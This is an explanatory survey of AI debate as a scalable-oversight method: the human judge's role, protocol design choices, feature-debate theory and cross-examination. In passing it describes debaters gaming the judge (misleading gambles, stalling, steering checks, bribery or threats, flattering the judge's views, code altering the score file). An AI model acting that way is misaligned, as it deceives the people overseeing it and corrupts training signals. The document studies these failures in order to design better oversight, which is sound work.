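# Human judgement in formal AI debate: where people decide and how their input is weighted

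## What an AI debate is and what the human judge does in it

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems in which two of them, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question and a judge decides which one wins. The judge is a person, a group of people, or a model that stands in for a person. Each debater earns a reward when the judge sides with it. The protocol is the set of rules for who may say what, when the debate ends, what gets checked, and how the winner is decided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer check unaided.

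### Why people need help to judge AI answers

Companies train language models partly on human feedback. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. People can label a picture themselves, so they can show the system what to do. They cannot perform a robot's backflip, but they can recognise a good one. Irving and colleagues argued that harder tasks have answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

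Sometimes a model's output is too long for experts to check all of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right. But paying experts to read a whole contract closely to label one training example would be far too expensive.

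A research report has both problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent that receives a broad question in quantitative social science, perhaps with some data sources, and returns a paper and the code behind it. The agent makes many decisions that could reasonably have gone another way, and it has to respect requirements that nobody wrote into the task. For instance, it should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one. A reader who sees only the finished paper may be unable to tell if it did, and even an expert would find the full output very hard to judge directly.

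Another AI system could point out the flaws, but the reader may be unable to judge its criticism either, since an alleged flaw can itself be mistaken, and so can the reply to it. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed a debate, in which criticism and reply continue until the remaining dispute is one a person can decide.

### One debate from question to reward

Suppose the agent's report concludes that a job-training scheme raised wages, based on a comparison between districts that ran the scheme and districts that did not. The comparison is valid only if wages in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the scheme. The judge, who has an afternoon and no background in labour economics, has to decide whether that assumption is reasonable.

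At the start of the debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. Alice, the agent that wrote the report, answers that the assumption is reasonable, and Bob, the opposing debater, answers that it is not. (Alice and Bob are the customary names in this literature.) In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many experiments assign the sides instead, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both arrangements in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a proposer-critic form, in which one debater proposes an answer and the other may agree or disagree with it.

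Then the debaters take turns making short statements. Alice claims that 66 of the 99 published papers on comparable schemes are sound and support the assumption. Bob challenges only one of the 66, objecting that its data come from cities, while the districts in the report are rural. Alice replies that an appendix table in that paper covers rural districts, and quotes the table. Bob answers that the table begins only after the scheme in that paper had started, so it is no evidence of how wages would have moved without the scheme. The judge can now settle the dispute without knowing any economics, by checking whether the years in the table come before or after the start of the scheme. She sees that they come after, and finds for Bob.

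She could do this only because the table was genuine. Irving and colleagues make that a condition of the method, because a debate over a coin toss is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge saw verified quotations highlighted in yellow, so she could tell the source's words from the debaters' claims about the source.

The debate also left out almost all the considerations for and against the assumption, which two colleagues talking it over would have listed. Irving and colleagues intend this, and illustrate it with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob points to an expedited service that takes two weeks. If Alice had responded to Bob's first move by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should have lost, because switching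 arguments counts as conceding that Bali beat Alaska, the answer under debate. They expect strong opponents, each looking for the other's weakest point, to pick out the line of argument that matters, so that a single line is evidence about all the lines nobody explored.

For the same reason, the debate should continue until the losing debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, even if she feels sure earlier. She may well have felt sure after Bob's remark about cities, and again after Alice produced the table.

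The final step is to reward the debaters. In the simplest version, the winner's reward equals the loser's penalty, which makes the game zero-sum. The reward can also be graded, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), where a model voted eight times on each debate and each debater's reward was its share of the votes. Six votes for Alice meant 0.75 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob. Strictly, this is a constant-sum game, since the two rewards add up to one, but the incentives are the same. When only winning counts, a debater that is behind has reason to gamble, and a misleading claim can be such a gamble. Under a graded reward, a move that worsens the debater's position on average also lowers its reward on average.

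Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but thought this would make debate less safe. Nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base the reward, so the debaters could settle on false statements that are consistent with each other, and neither would have any reason to expose the other.

The proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The wage example suggests why this could be true. Suppose fewer than half of the 99 papers support the assumption. Then Alice has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66 she listed, and Bob needs to expose only one. Alice has to be ready to defend whichever paper Bob picks, and each defence adds statements that could contradict something the judge can look up. If lying is reliably harder, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly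 as they can, and training should push them towards it. Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, but said that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Debate can fail if the judge already believes the false answer so firmly that no argument moves her. It can also fail if Alice can easily produce an argument with a flaw that Bob has no practical way of finding. Researchers call this second failure the obfuscated arguments problem, and according to Li and colleagues it was a major obstacle for the theory of debate.

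### Training a model and deciding a single case

Someone could use the verdict in this example to train Alice and Bob, or to decide whether to rely on this particular report.

In training, the debaters hold many debates on different questions, and the verdicts are used to update them. In the original proposal, a user of the trained system sees only the opening answer, because the debates have already served their purpose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the debate running after training but without people in it, and the user would trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes continuing training for as long as the system is in use, so that its honesty does not drift.

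A debate can directly assist a person with one decision to make, who reads all of it or just the end and acts on what she concludes. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this use from debate as a source of reward labels, and say their own experiments concern reward labels.

A designer should know early on whether the judge's verdicts will settle a single question or train the debaters, because mistakes do different damage in each case. A wrong verdict on the wage report spoils one decision. In training, an occasional random mistake matters little among thousands of verdicts, but if judges repeatedly make the same mistake on one kind of question, the debaters can learn to cause it on purpose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out that the theory's promise of accurate supervision applies only to debaters that have already finished training on that judge's verdicts, so it doesn't cover two off-the-shelf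 models arguing about a report.

Training also needs verdicts faster than people can give them. Irving and colleagues expected this and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts. The model would decide most debates, and people would judge some of the same ones to check how closely it matches them. A model that gives verdicts in place of a person is called an AI judge. It is usually weaker than the debaters, so that it stands in for a person who knows less than they do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates with both human and AI judges. They recruited people from outside the relevant fields because those are the people who need the help.

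Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the opposing debater contributes anything. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent. In the wage example, the judge would hear only from Alice but could ask her questions. Michael and colleagues introduced the comparison and made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, as a deliberately bad case of RLHF. Outside the laboratory, people usually use AI in a way that resembles consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person using an AI system typically sees one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

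Theorists replace the judge with an even simpler model, the human-judgement oracle, which is a black box that takes a small question and returns an answer, possibly a random one. For Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater that consults the oracle is predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time. Each question that the verifier (the formal counterpart of the judge) puts to the oracle stands for a question to a human rater, so they can count how much human effort a protocol needs. Zhang and colleagues note that such models treat human answers as correct by definition, although a real person can make mistakes, such as misreading the years in a table.

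### Who sets the rules, who asks and who judges

"The human" in a debate may be several people. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* distinguishes the designer of the debate, the person who selects the question and the judge who determines the winner, and adds that one person may fill all three roles. In the wage example, the designer could be an engineer who limits each statement to 200 words and requires that quotations be genuine. The question could come from a ministry that wants to know whether to extend the scheme, and the judge could be a paid rater. A single economist could also fill all three roles to check her own agent's report.

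When different people hold the roles, knowledge gets lost between them. The ministry may care only about rural districts but forget to say so, and the rater can then give a sound verdict on the wrong question. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the same gap in ordinary feedback training, where the overseer who gives the reward sees what the person asked for but not what they had in mind. Better arguments about the question as written do not supply this missing information.

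The judge also does some of the designer's work. Software can block a debater from repeating a phrase word for word, but a judge has to notice when a debater makes an old point in new words. So even a judge whose only official task is to name a winner enforces part of the protocol, and needs instructions for doing that too.

In the wage debate, the judge read the dates in a table and found that Alice had misdescribed a paper. The protocol determines how this affects the outcome. If a debater loses as soon as the judge rejects one of its claims, Bob wins. If the paper is only dropped from the count, Alice still has 65 of 99, which is more than half, and she wins. The first rule gives Alice a reason to be careful about every paper on the list, but she can lose over an honest mistake. The second rule avoids that, but it also lets her get away with a fair amount of padding. The judge could also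 have had a different role, for example choosing which paper to check, reading the whole exchange and giving a probability, or voting alongside other judges. Anyone designing or assessing a debate therefore has to ask at which stages a person decides and by what rule that decision counts towards the outcome.

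## Choosing which parts of the debate a person decides

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a 2019 paper by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, lists the possible stages and separates the designer, the questioner and the judge. It describes a debate as a game with an environment, which the designer usually has to accept, and design elements she can change.

### The debate as a game

The first part of the environment is a set of possible worlds, each with a probability. In one world, wages in the two groups of districts would have moved in parallel without the training scheme, and in another they would have drifted apart. The environment also includes all possible questions and answers, and a measure of how far each answer is from the truth, for example 0 for a correct yes and 1 for a wrong one. The last part is the set of experiments the judge can run. These are checks that take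 little effort and give her evidence about which world she is in, such as looking up the years in Alice's table.

The designer can choose the question and its legal answers, the language of the debate, the arguments a debater may make at each point, the stopping rule, the way to select an experiment, and the debaters' payoffs.

Both debaters see the world and the question, and each gives an answer without seeing the other's. They then take turns arguing until the stopping rule applies. One experiment follows, and its result and the transcript together determine the payoffs, which sum to zero. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, and its distance from the truth is the debate error. Kovařík and Carey grade a design by the largest error that can occur when both debaters play as well as possible, and they call the debate truth-promoting if that error is zero.

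Kovařík and Carey suggest treating the judge as a parameter, J, rather than as a player. J is a fixed setting of the game, like the size of the board in Go. It determines which answers and arguments are legal, when the debate ends, which experiment takes place and what the payoffs are, but not the environment or the language. If a paid rater replaces the economist in the wage debate, Alice and Bob are playing a different game, even though the written rules are the same.

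When the judge is modelled as a parameter rather than a player, she has no payoff of her own and does not adapt to the debaters. A theorist can therefore hold everything else constant and study how the debate error changes from one judge to another, though Kovařík and Carey leave that analysis to others. Later theory by Li and colleagues gives the judge a stricter role, describing a protocol as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the human should evaluate their arguments.

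### What software can enforce and what needs a person

Software can restrict the allowed answers to yes and no, which makes verdicts easy to score. But the truth about the wage report may be "yes, for urban districts only", so neither answer is right. The person writing the question has to notice this. Otherwise, the debaters will use their turns to argue about what the question means, or the judge will have to choose the less wrong answer.

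The designer also decides whether to assign each debater an answer or let it choose. Carro and colleagues assigned the answers in their 2026 experiments with human judges, and required each debater to keep to the broader position behind its statement. They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position and word it differently. Debaters that choose their own answers may also side with the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They told four models about a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own, then asked which side the model wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge. A designer who lets debaters choose should therefore probably tell them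 little about the judge.

The language debaters use can be as narrow as binary code, which software can fully enforce. A richer language lets debaters make high-level claims and commits them to the consequences. Kovařík and Carey imagine a dispute over a photograph in which the judge can inspect only one pixel. Alice says the photograph shows a dog, and that the brown patch in the middle is its ear. Bob replies that the patch is a collar on a white cat. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, which the judge then inspects. With a richer language, a person has to work out what each claim commits a debater to. A language is too narrow if the debater with the right answer cannot state its objection, and too loose if the debaters keep disputing what they meant earlier. The choice also includes length limits. In 2026, Carro and colleagues limited their debaters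 to 100 words per turn to hold human readers' attention.

If the rules for legal arguments ban repeated strings, a person still has to catch repeats that are rephrased. The same person could also remove other arguments before the judge sees them. *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* proposes giving this job to a mediator, modelled on American courts, which exclude some relevant evidence because it is likely to mislead the people deciding the case. This protects the judge from misleading arguments, but it gives the mediator power over the outcome, and a debater may lose because the mediator misunderstood its best point. A designer could check for this by showing a second judge a sample of the removed arguments and counting how many verdicts change.

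Setting the speaking order takes no human time, but a poor choice can strongly bias the judge. In the 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues compared simultaneous turns with sequential ones, in which the second speaker reads the first speaker's new argument before replying. Under sequential turns, the judge favoured the second speaker by far more than chance would explain in five of the six pairings of models. The judge was an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the size of the effect in people is unknown. Simultaneous turns are still the safer choice, since software can enforce them and show the judge the arguments in both orders.

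A fixed number of rounds is the simplest stopping rule and makes the cost predictable. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge reads the transcript after a set number of rounds. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) adapted their rules for an AI judge, which comments and asks questions after each round, eventually ends the debate and assigns a probability to each answer. Unlike a fixed limit, a person can recognise that nobody has said anything relevant for a while, but can also stop too soon, just after a persuasive but false point. A fixed limit is too short if the final turns still change many verdicts.

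Stopping a debate early saves time, and it is safe when the remaining arguments can't change who wins. This can be calculated if the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, so that their strengths add up, and each debater uses the strongest ones first. An argument's strength is how much it changes the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. Suppose Alice has answered 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so Alice wins if the judge ends above the midpoint of 0.5, where the log-odds are 0. After three of five rounds, the judge's log-odds are 2.5, a probability of about 92%. Bob's latest argument moved the judge by 1. Unless he has held back a stronger one, his two remaining arguments can lower the log-odds only to 0.5, or 62%, and Alice still wins.

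A fixed rule can also determine the experiment, such as always checking the last claim in dispute. Zhang and colleagues note that in formal debate protocols the verifier is an efficient algorithm, which needs only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim. A person who chooses freely can use her knowledge of the subject, but a skilled debater can steer her towards a claim that will pass the check. The sign of this is a series of successful checks that would have had the same result whichever answer was correct. Some experiments are themselves dangerous. Kovařík and Carey allow for experiments that bypass the debate and set the payoffs directly, as might happen if the judge ran a debater's code and it altered the file that held the scores.

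Laboratory studies often withhold information that a real judge would have. In the self-play study, the judge cannot see the background text. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most positive findings on debate come from settings with artificial barriers like this one. Someone who plans to give the judge the full report and its data should therefore be cautious about copying a protocol that worked when the judge had neither.

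Software can calculate the debaters' rewards, but someone has to supply the verdict or probability they are based on. One of Kovařík and Carey's rules takes the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, then subtracts the distance between the debater's own answer and that belief. If Alice answered 0.9, Bob answered 0.2 and the judge ends at 0.7, Alice gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and Bob gets −0.3. They also mention dividing a reward in inverse proportion to the distances, which in this example gives Alice five sevenths and Bob two sevenths. The second rule puts more weight on predicting the judge exactly, because it gives extra reward for answers very close to her final belief. Under either rule, debaters aim at what the judge will believe. If their opening answers follow her known opinions from one question to the next, the rewards are training them to predict what she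 thinks.

### Interruptions, suspicion and unknown preferences

In the basic game, the judge speaks only at the end. Kovařík and Carey model a judge who speaks earlier as a chance player with a fixed strategy, like the dice in a board game. For example, she might ask about rural districts in 70% of the debates where nobody has mentioned them. The debaters can learn such habits and plan around them, but she does not learn theirs. Experiments with judges who ask questions show how far real people differ from this model, but it still gives a reason to vary the questions.

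A judge may also be allowed to disregard a suspicious or uninformative debate. This protects her from adopting an answer she distrusts, but the designer has to decide what score the debaters then receive. If both get 0, a debater that expects to score −0.3 gains by making the debate look suspicious. If both lose something, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the debaters share an interest in not exposing each other's faults. Excluding disregarded debates from the scoring doesn't help much, because the losing debater still escapes its loss. A designer who includes the option should track how often judges use it and which debater was behind at the time.

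The judge also needs a reason to suspect that a debater argued unfairly. Kovařík and Carey discuss holding a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly, but warn that this question may be harder to judge than the original one. They also mention testing whether the discussion improved the judge's score in an exam on the subject.

Another extension drops the assumption that debaters know everything about the world, which matters most for human preferences. Two debaters can know every restaurant in a city and still not know that the person asking dislikes noise. As with the ministry's unstated interest in rural districts, a person has to supply the missing preference, either in the question or by interrupting the debate. To check whether debaters are missing a preference, a designer can ask the questioner after the verdict whether the debate was about what she wanted to know.

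### How much the judge can take in

To get exact results, Kovařík and Carey use a simplified version of debate called feature debate. The world is a list of features, and each argument reveals the value of one of them. Nobody lies, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge knows how probable each world is and updates correctly, but hears only 2N arguments, N from each debater.

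Suppose a judge must determine the parity of five random bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the judge can take in four arguments, so N = 2. If the debaters reveal 1, 0, 1 and 1, the judge has seen three ones, but the total is odd if the hidden bit is 0 and even if it is 1. The judge's belief that the total is odd therefore stays at one half, as it would after seeing any four or fewer of the bits.

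Honesty is a losing strategy in this debate. Suppose the total is odd, so the true answer is 1. Alice answers 1 and Bob answers one half. The judge ends at one half, so Bob's distance is 0, Alice's is 0.5, and her payoff is −0.5. Both debaters do best by answering one half, which is wrong by 0.5 whatever the bits are.

Kovařík and Carey prove that N rounds are enough if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, whatever the opponent does. For five bits, this means five rounds, or ten arguments. That is twice as many as cooperating debaters would need, because Bob can spend his turns on irrelevant features. A judge who hears only eight arguments may learn just four relevant bits from Alice and leave their estimate at one half. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error after N rounds can be as large as 1.

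Parity is an extreme case because the last bit matters as much as all the others together. When each further detail matters less, as a street address does once we know the city, Kovařík and Carey show that the debate can get close to the truth long before the judge has seen everything. A better language also helps. If Alice could claim that the first three bits contain an even number of ones and the last two an odd number, Bob would have to say which part he disputes, and repeating this would leave a single bit for the judge to look up. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) similarly measures the judge's work by the smallest number of transcript bits the judge must inspect to decide correctly.

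Debates on other questions fail in ways that a designer might recognise. Suppose the question is whether all five bits are 1, and they are. Alice needs five arguments to prove it, while Bob only has to avoid helping her. If the debate has two rounds, she reveals two bits, and the judge gives her answer a probability of one in eight. Bob can also stall by raising alarming but harmless problems. If each problem takes him one turn to raise and her two to answer, two of them use up four of Alice's five turns.

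The judge can also be repeatedly confident and wrong. In the parity example, suppose each bit has only a 5% chance of being 1, but all five are 1. Before any argument, she thinks an odd total has a 20% chance. As she learns each bit, her estimate changes to 83%, 14%, 91%, 5% and finally 100%. If she stops after four bits, she is 95% sure that the total is even, when it is odd.

This suggests testing a debate by running it again with the speaking order reversed. With two arguments each and best play on both sides, the judge ends at 14% if the debater arguing for "even" speaks last, and at 83% if the other one does. Kovařík and Carey recommend treating a large effect of speaking order as a sign that the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. Randomising the order makes the contest fair to the debaters, but the result still depends on who speaks last. A designer can run the test on questions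 where nobody knows the truth, but the second debate needs a new judge, since the first has already heard the arguments.

### A judge who reasons badly

The judge in feature debate is far better than any real one. Apart from limited patience, her main weakness is that she treats each revealed feature as if it had been selected at random, when a debater picked it to win. Real judges also start with wrong beliefs. Kovařík and Carey propose modelling this by giving the judge a mistaken set of probabilities. Suppose the bits in the last example are fair coin flips, but the judge wrongly thinks that ones are rare. The correct belief is one half until the fifth bit, but hers still swings from 83% to 14% to 91%. The debaters now gain by exploiting her mistake when they choose what to reveal.

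The model also leaves out strategies that manipulate the judge. A debater could find a "bug" in the judge, or threaten or bribe her. A threat only has to be believable to work. Kenton and colleagues, who trained models through debate in 2026, think exploiting the judge is the default outcome with current models and protocols unless the designer restricts the players. Buhl and colleagues list good human input as a separate condition for debate to work, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments. So good rules for the other stages can't make up for a judge who gets the final question wrong.

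Results from human participants are consistent with this. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the rules fixed the number, length and order of turns, and people in the basic debate condition only chose between two statements and rated their confidence. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, so more than four in ten verdicts were still wrong.

Prior beliefs can also make a judge look reliable. In the 2025 experiments, the AI judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its repeated simultaneous debates, although the debaters changed. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. One side may also have had the better case, and questions of opinion have no answer key to check this against. Asking judges for their view before the debate takes a few seconds and helps separate the two explanations.

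### Where the human time goes

The total time people spend on a decision depends mostly on how often they have to make it. A debate with three turns of 100 words from each side is 600 words long and takes three minutes to read at 200 words a minute, so reading ten thousand of them takes 500 hours. If a person also screens each of the six turns for half a minute, that adds another 500 hours. Banning repeated strings takes an engineer the same time whether there are ten debates or ten thousand. The times in the table are estimates for a debate of this size.

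| Stage | What software can control | What a person can control | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and legal answers | Form of the answers, such as yes or no | Wording, and whether any legal answer could be true | Minutes per question |
| Language | Format and length | How abstract claims may be, and what they commit a debater to | Mostly once, at design; richer claims take longer to judge |
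| Legal arguments | Speaking order and exact repetition | Rephrased, irrelevant or misleading points | About 3 minutes per debate to screen six turns |
| Interruptions | Prepared questions at set points | Questions about missing facts or preferences | The judge has to follow the debate live |
| Stopping | Number of rounds | Whether anything relevant remains to be said | None with a fixed limit; otherwise a decision after each round |
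| Experiment | Selection by a rule, and checks of quotations | Which claim to check, and checks that need judgement | A minute or two for a date in a table; far more to rerun an analysis |
| Verdict and payoffs | Calculation of rewards from the verdict | The winner, or a probability for each answer | About 3 minutes of reading, plus time to decide |
| Disregarding a debate | Flags, such as a verdict that changes with speaking order | Whether to discard the debate | A second reading of flagged debates |

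## Reducing a hard question to ones a person can answer

A person who judges whole debates has to read them, which takes 500 hours for ten thousand debates, even short ones. Theorists have mostly studied a design in which she does much less work. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small question. She answers it, perhaps without ever learning what the debate was about, and a fixed rule turns her answer into a verdict.

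### The person as a black box

To prove results about this design, theorists replace the person with a "human-judgement oracle". It takes a question written as a string of bits and, in a single step, returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. In the simplest version, it always gives the same answer to the same question.

The rest of the task becomes a computation that can call the oracle. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), this computation represents a plan in ordinary language, and each call to the oracle represents asking a person one question. For the 99 papers in the wage debate, the plan could be to ask whether each paper is sound and supports the assumption, count the yeses, and answer yes if there are at least 50. A person would answer the 99 questions, and software can do the counting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the oracle to represent other outside feedback,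 such as search results or a camera reading.

The plan therefore determines which questions a person could be asked. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the plan is typically a tree whose leaves are the questions for people. It also specifies when to consult people and how to train them, and the debate is only a way to avoid running the whole plan.

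Treating people as a black box rules out some powerful proof techniques. Computer scientists proved around 1990 that a single untrusted machine can convince a fast checker of the answers to extremely hard problems. The method rewrites the computation as equations and tests them at random points. Nobody can rewrite a rater's opinion of a paper as equations, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such theorems become false once the computation may query a black box. Having two debaters compete restores the lost ability to check hard problems, which is the theoretical reason for having Bob as well as Alice.

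### What unlimited debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, the usual definition of a feasible computation. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Alone, this judge can answer only easy questions. If Alice may show it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may then reply, it can settle whether Alice has a move that beats every reply. Each further round widens the range of questions it can settle.

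When the number of rounds may also grow as a power of the question's length, perfect play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a feasible amount of memory, however long it runs. One such question is who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play. The judge only checks that the moves were legal and counts the score, so it never has to understand the strategy.

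Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her count, and says four are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. Bob disputes the second count. Alice splits it into two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the count for 8 to 11. She then claims one prime among 8 and 9 and another among 10 and 11. Bob picks 8 and 9, Alice has to say which is prime, and she chooses 9. The judge finds that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. The debate takes four rounds for sixteen numbers and would take about twenty for a million, since doubling the range adds only one round.

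The judge did a few additions and checked one number, but the debaters have to do far more work, because an honest Alice needs the exact count for every range Bob might pick. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes with up to n binary digits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For 200 binary digits, that is roughly 2^100 steps, or more than 10^30.

The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call such results analogies and do not expect learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. Debaters with limited computing power run into the obfuscated arguments problem, because Bob may be unable to say which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* after experiments with human debaters.

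The final question also has to be one that the person can answer. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to whether one statement about "functors" follows from three others that they both accept. The judge can check that without knowing what a functor is, just as the judge in the wage debate could compare dates without knowing economics. But "is this paper sound?" may not reduce to anything so simple, in which case the final question still needs an expert.

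### Cross-examination

Brown-Cohen and colleagues drop the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. They call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computing and the verifier needs far less. The honest debater must win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. This requirement formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

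With fixed human answers, their protocol would handle the plan for the 99 papers as follows:

1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down the result of every step. Paper 1 is a yes, so the count is 1; paper 2 is a no, so the count is still 1; and so on up to a final count of 66. This record is the transcript.
2. Bob carries out the plan himself and looks for a step that does not follow from the steps before it. He names one, say paper 41, and lists the parts of the transcript that it depends on.
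3. The verifier looks only at that step and those parts. If the step is an addition, software checks it. If it needs judgement, a person answers that one question.
4. Alice wins if the check confirms what she wrote, and Bob wins if it does not.

One check is enough because the final answer can be wrong only if some step doesn't follow correctly from the earlier ones. Bob can find such a step by running the plan once, and if there is none, any step he names will pass. A person answers only one question, whether the plan contains 99 or 99 million. But Alice loses over a single bad paper, even when the rest still form a majority.

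*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the research at OpenAI in late 2019 that the name cross-examination goes back to. As in a courtroom, Alice has to commit to every detail before she knows which one Bob will attack. The formal definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also lets the participants question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. In practice, a designer can question the same model again with the earlier messages removed, so that it can't adjust its new answers to fit its earlier ones.

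Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination, which works by halving, as in the prime example. Alice states everything the computation holds in memory at its midpoint, and Bob says which half contains the error. The verifier has to read these memory states, so its work grows with their size. For the 99 papers, the state is little more than a running count. For a contract in which any clause may refer to any earlier one, the state could be most of the contract, and cross-examination takes much less work.

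Both versions need a plan that people could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation, and Li and colleagues note that later protocols handle a broader class of problems. If Alice's conclusion rests on a pattern she picked up from thousands of papers and cannot write out as steps, Bob has no step to challenge. But Alice may invent the plan herself. If she is asked only whether caffeine helps college students learn, she can propose a plan for reviewing the studies, justify each part and carry it out. Bob can then challenge a step in either the justification or the execution. UK AISI's list of open problems includes bringing cross-examination into newer protocols that avoid obfuscated arguments.

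Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without Bob. They object that debate needs two AI models of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Their main protocols apply when changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the outcome. Suppose an outcome can change only if more than 1% of the answers change. Then a false outcome needs more than 1% false answers, and checking 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Alice also has to prove that she asked the right questions. If the outcome depends on every answer, the verifier would have to check them all. Bob saves human time by picking out the question to check, so a person answers one question instead of 300, even when the outcome depends on every answer.

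### Predicted answers and real ones

To fill in and check the transcript, Alice and Bob both have to predict the answer to every human question in the plan, using what they learned before the debates began or from earlier verdicts. Only the verifier's questions take human time. If they debate 1,000 contracts of 10,000 passages each, having people judge every passage would take ten million answers, while cross-examination takes at most 1,000.

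This saving depends on accurate predictions. If Alice predicts human answers correctly 99% of the time, a transcript with 10,000 predictions contains about 100 mistakes. Bob needs only one, so he can win nearly every debate, even when Alice's final answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may give the debaters too much power by letting them simulate human judgement very accurately on any question. They leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough. A designer can test for this problem on questions with known answers by checking whether Alice loses more often with correct answers as her transcripts get longer.

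### When people disagree about the answer

Real raters disagree. If 100 economists read paper 41, perhaps 75 would call it sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this with an oracle that answers at random, so each time it is asked about paper 41, it returns yes with probability 0.75, independently of its earlier answers. This makes the plan's final answer random too. The correct answer is yes if the plan returns yes more than two thirds of the time, and no if it returns yes less than one third of the time. The theorem covers only questions that meet one of these two conditions.

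Small errors can add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan returns yes only if people answer yes to all of 100 questions. If everyone would say yes to each question, the plan always returns yes, but if the probability of a yes falls to 99% on each, the plan returns yes only 37% of the time. A debater could therefore change the plan's usual answer from yes to no by misstating each probability by one percentage point, and a panel of ordinary size would not detect the difference on any one question.

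The theorem therefore requires the plan to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small changes in people's answers can change the result. A plan is K-Lipschitz if the probability of a final yes always changes by less than K times the largest change in the probability of a yes to any single question. K is about 1 for a plan that just returns the answer to one question, and at least 63 for the plan with 100 questions, because a change of one percentage point moved the result by 63.

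The debate again goes through the plan step by step. For each human question, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. She and Bob then draw the answer at random so that the plan can continue. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The answer is yes if the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability. For example, if Alice picks 0.7 and Bob picks 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below a stated probability of 0.75, so the answer is yes. The draw is fair as long as at least one of them picks at random.

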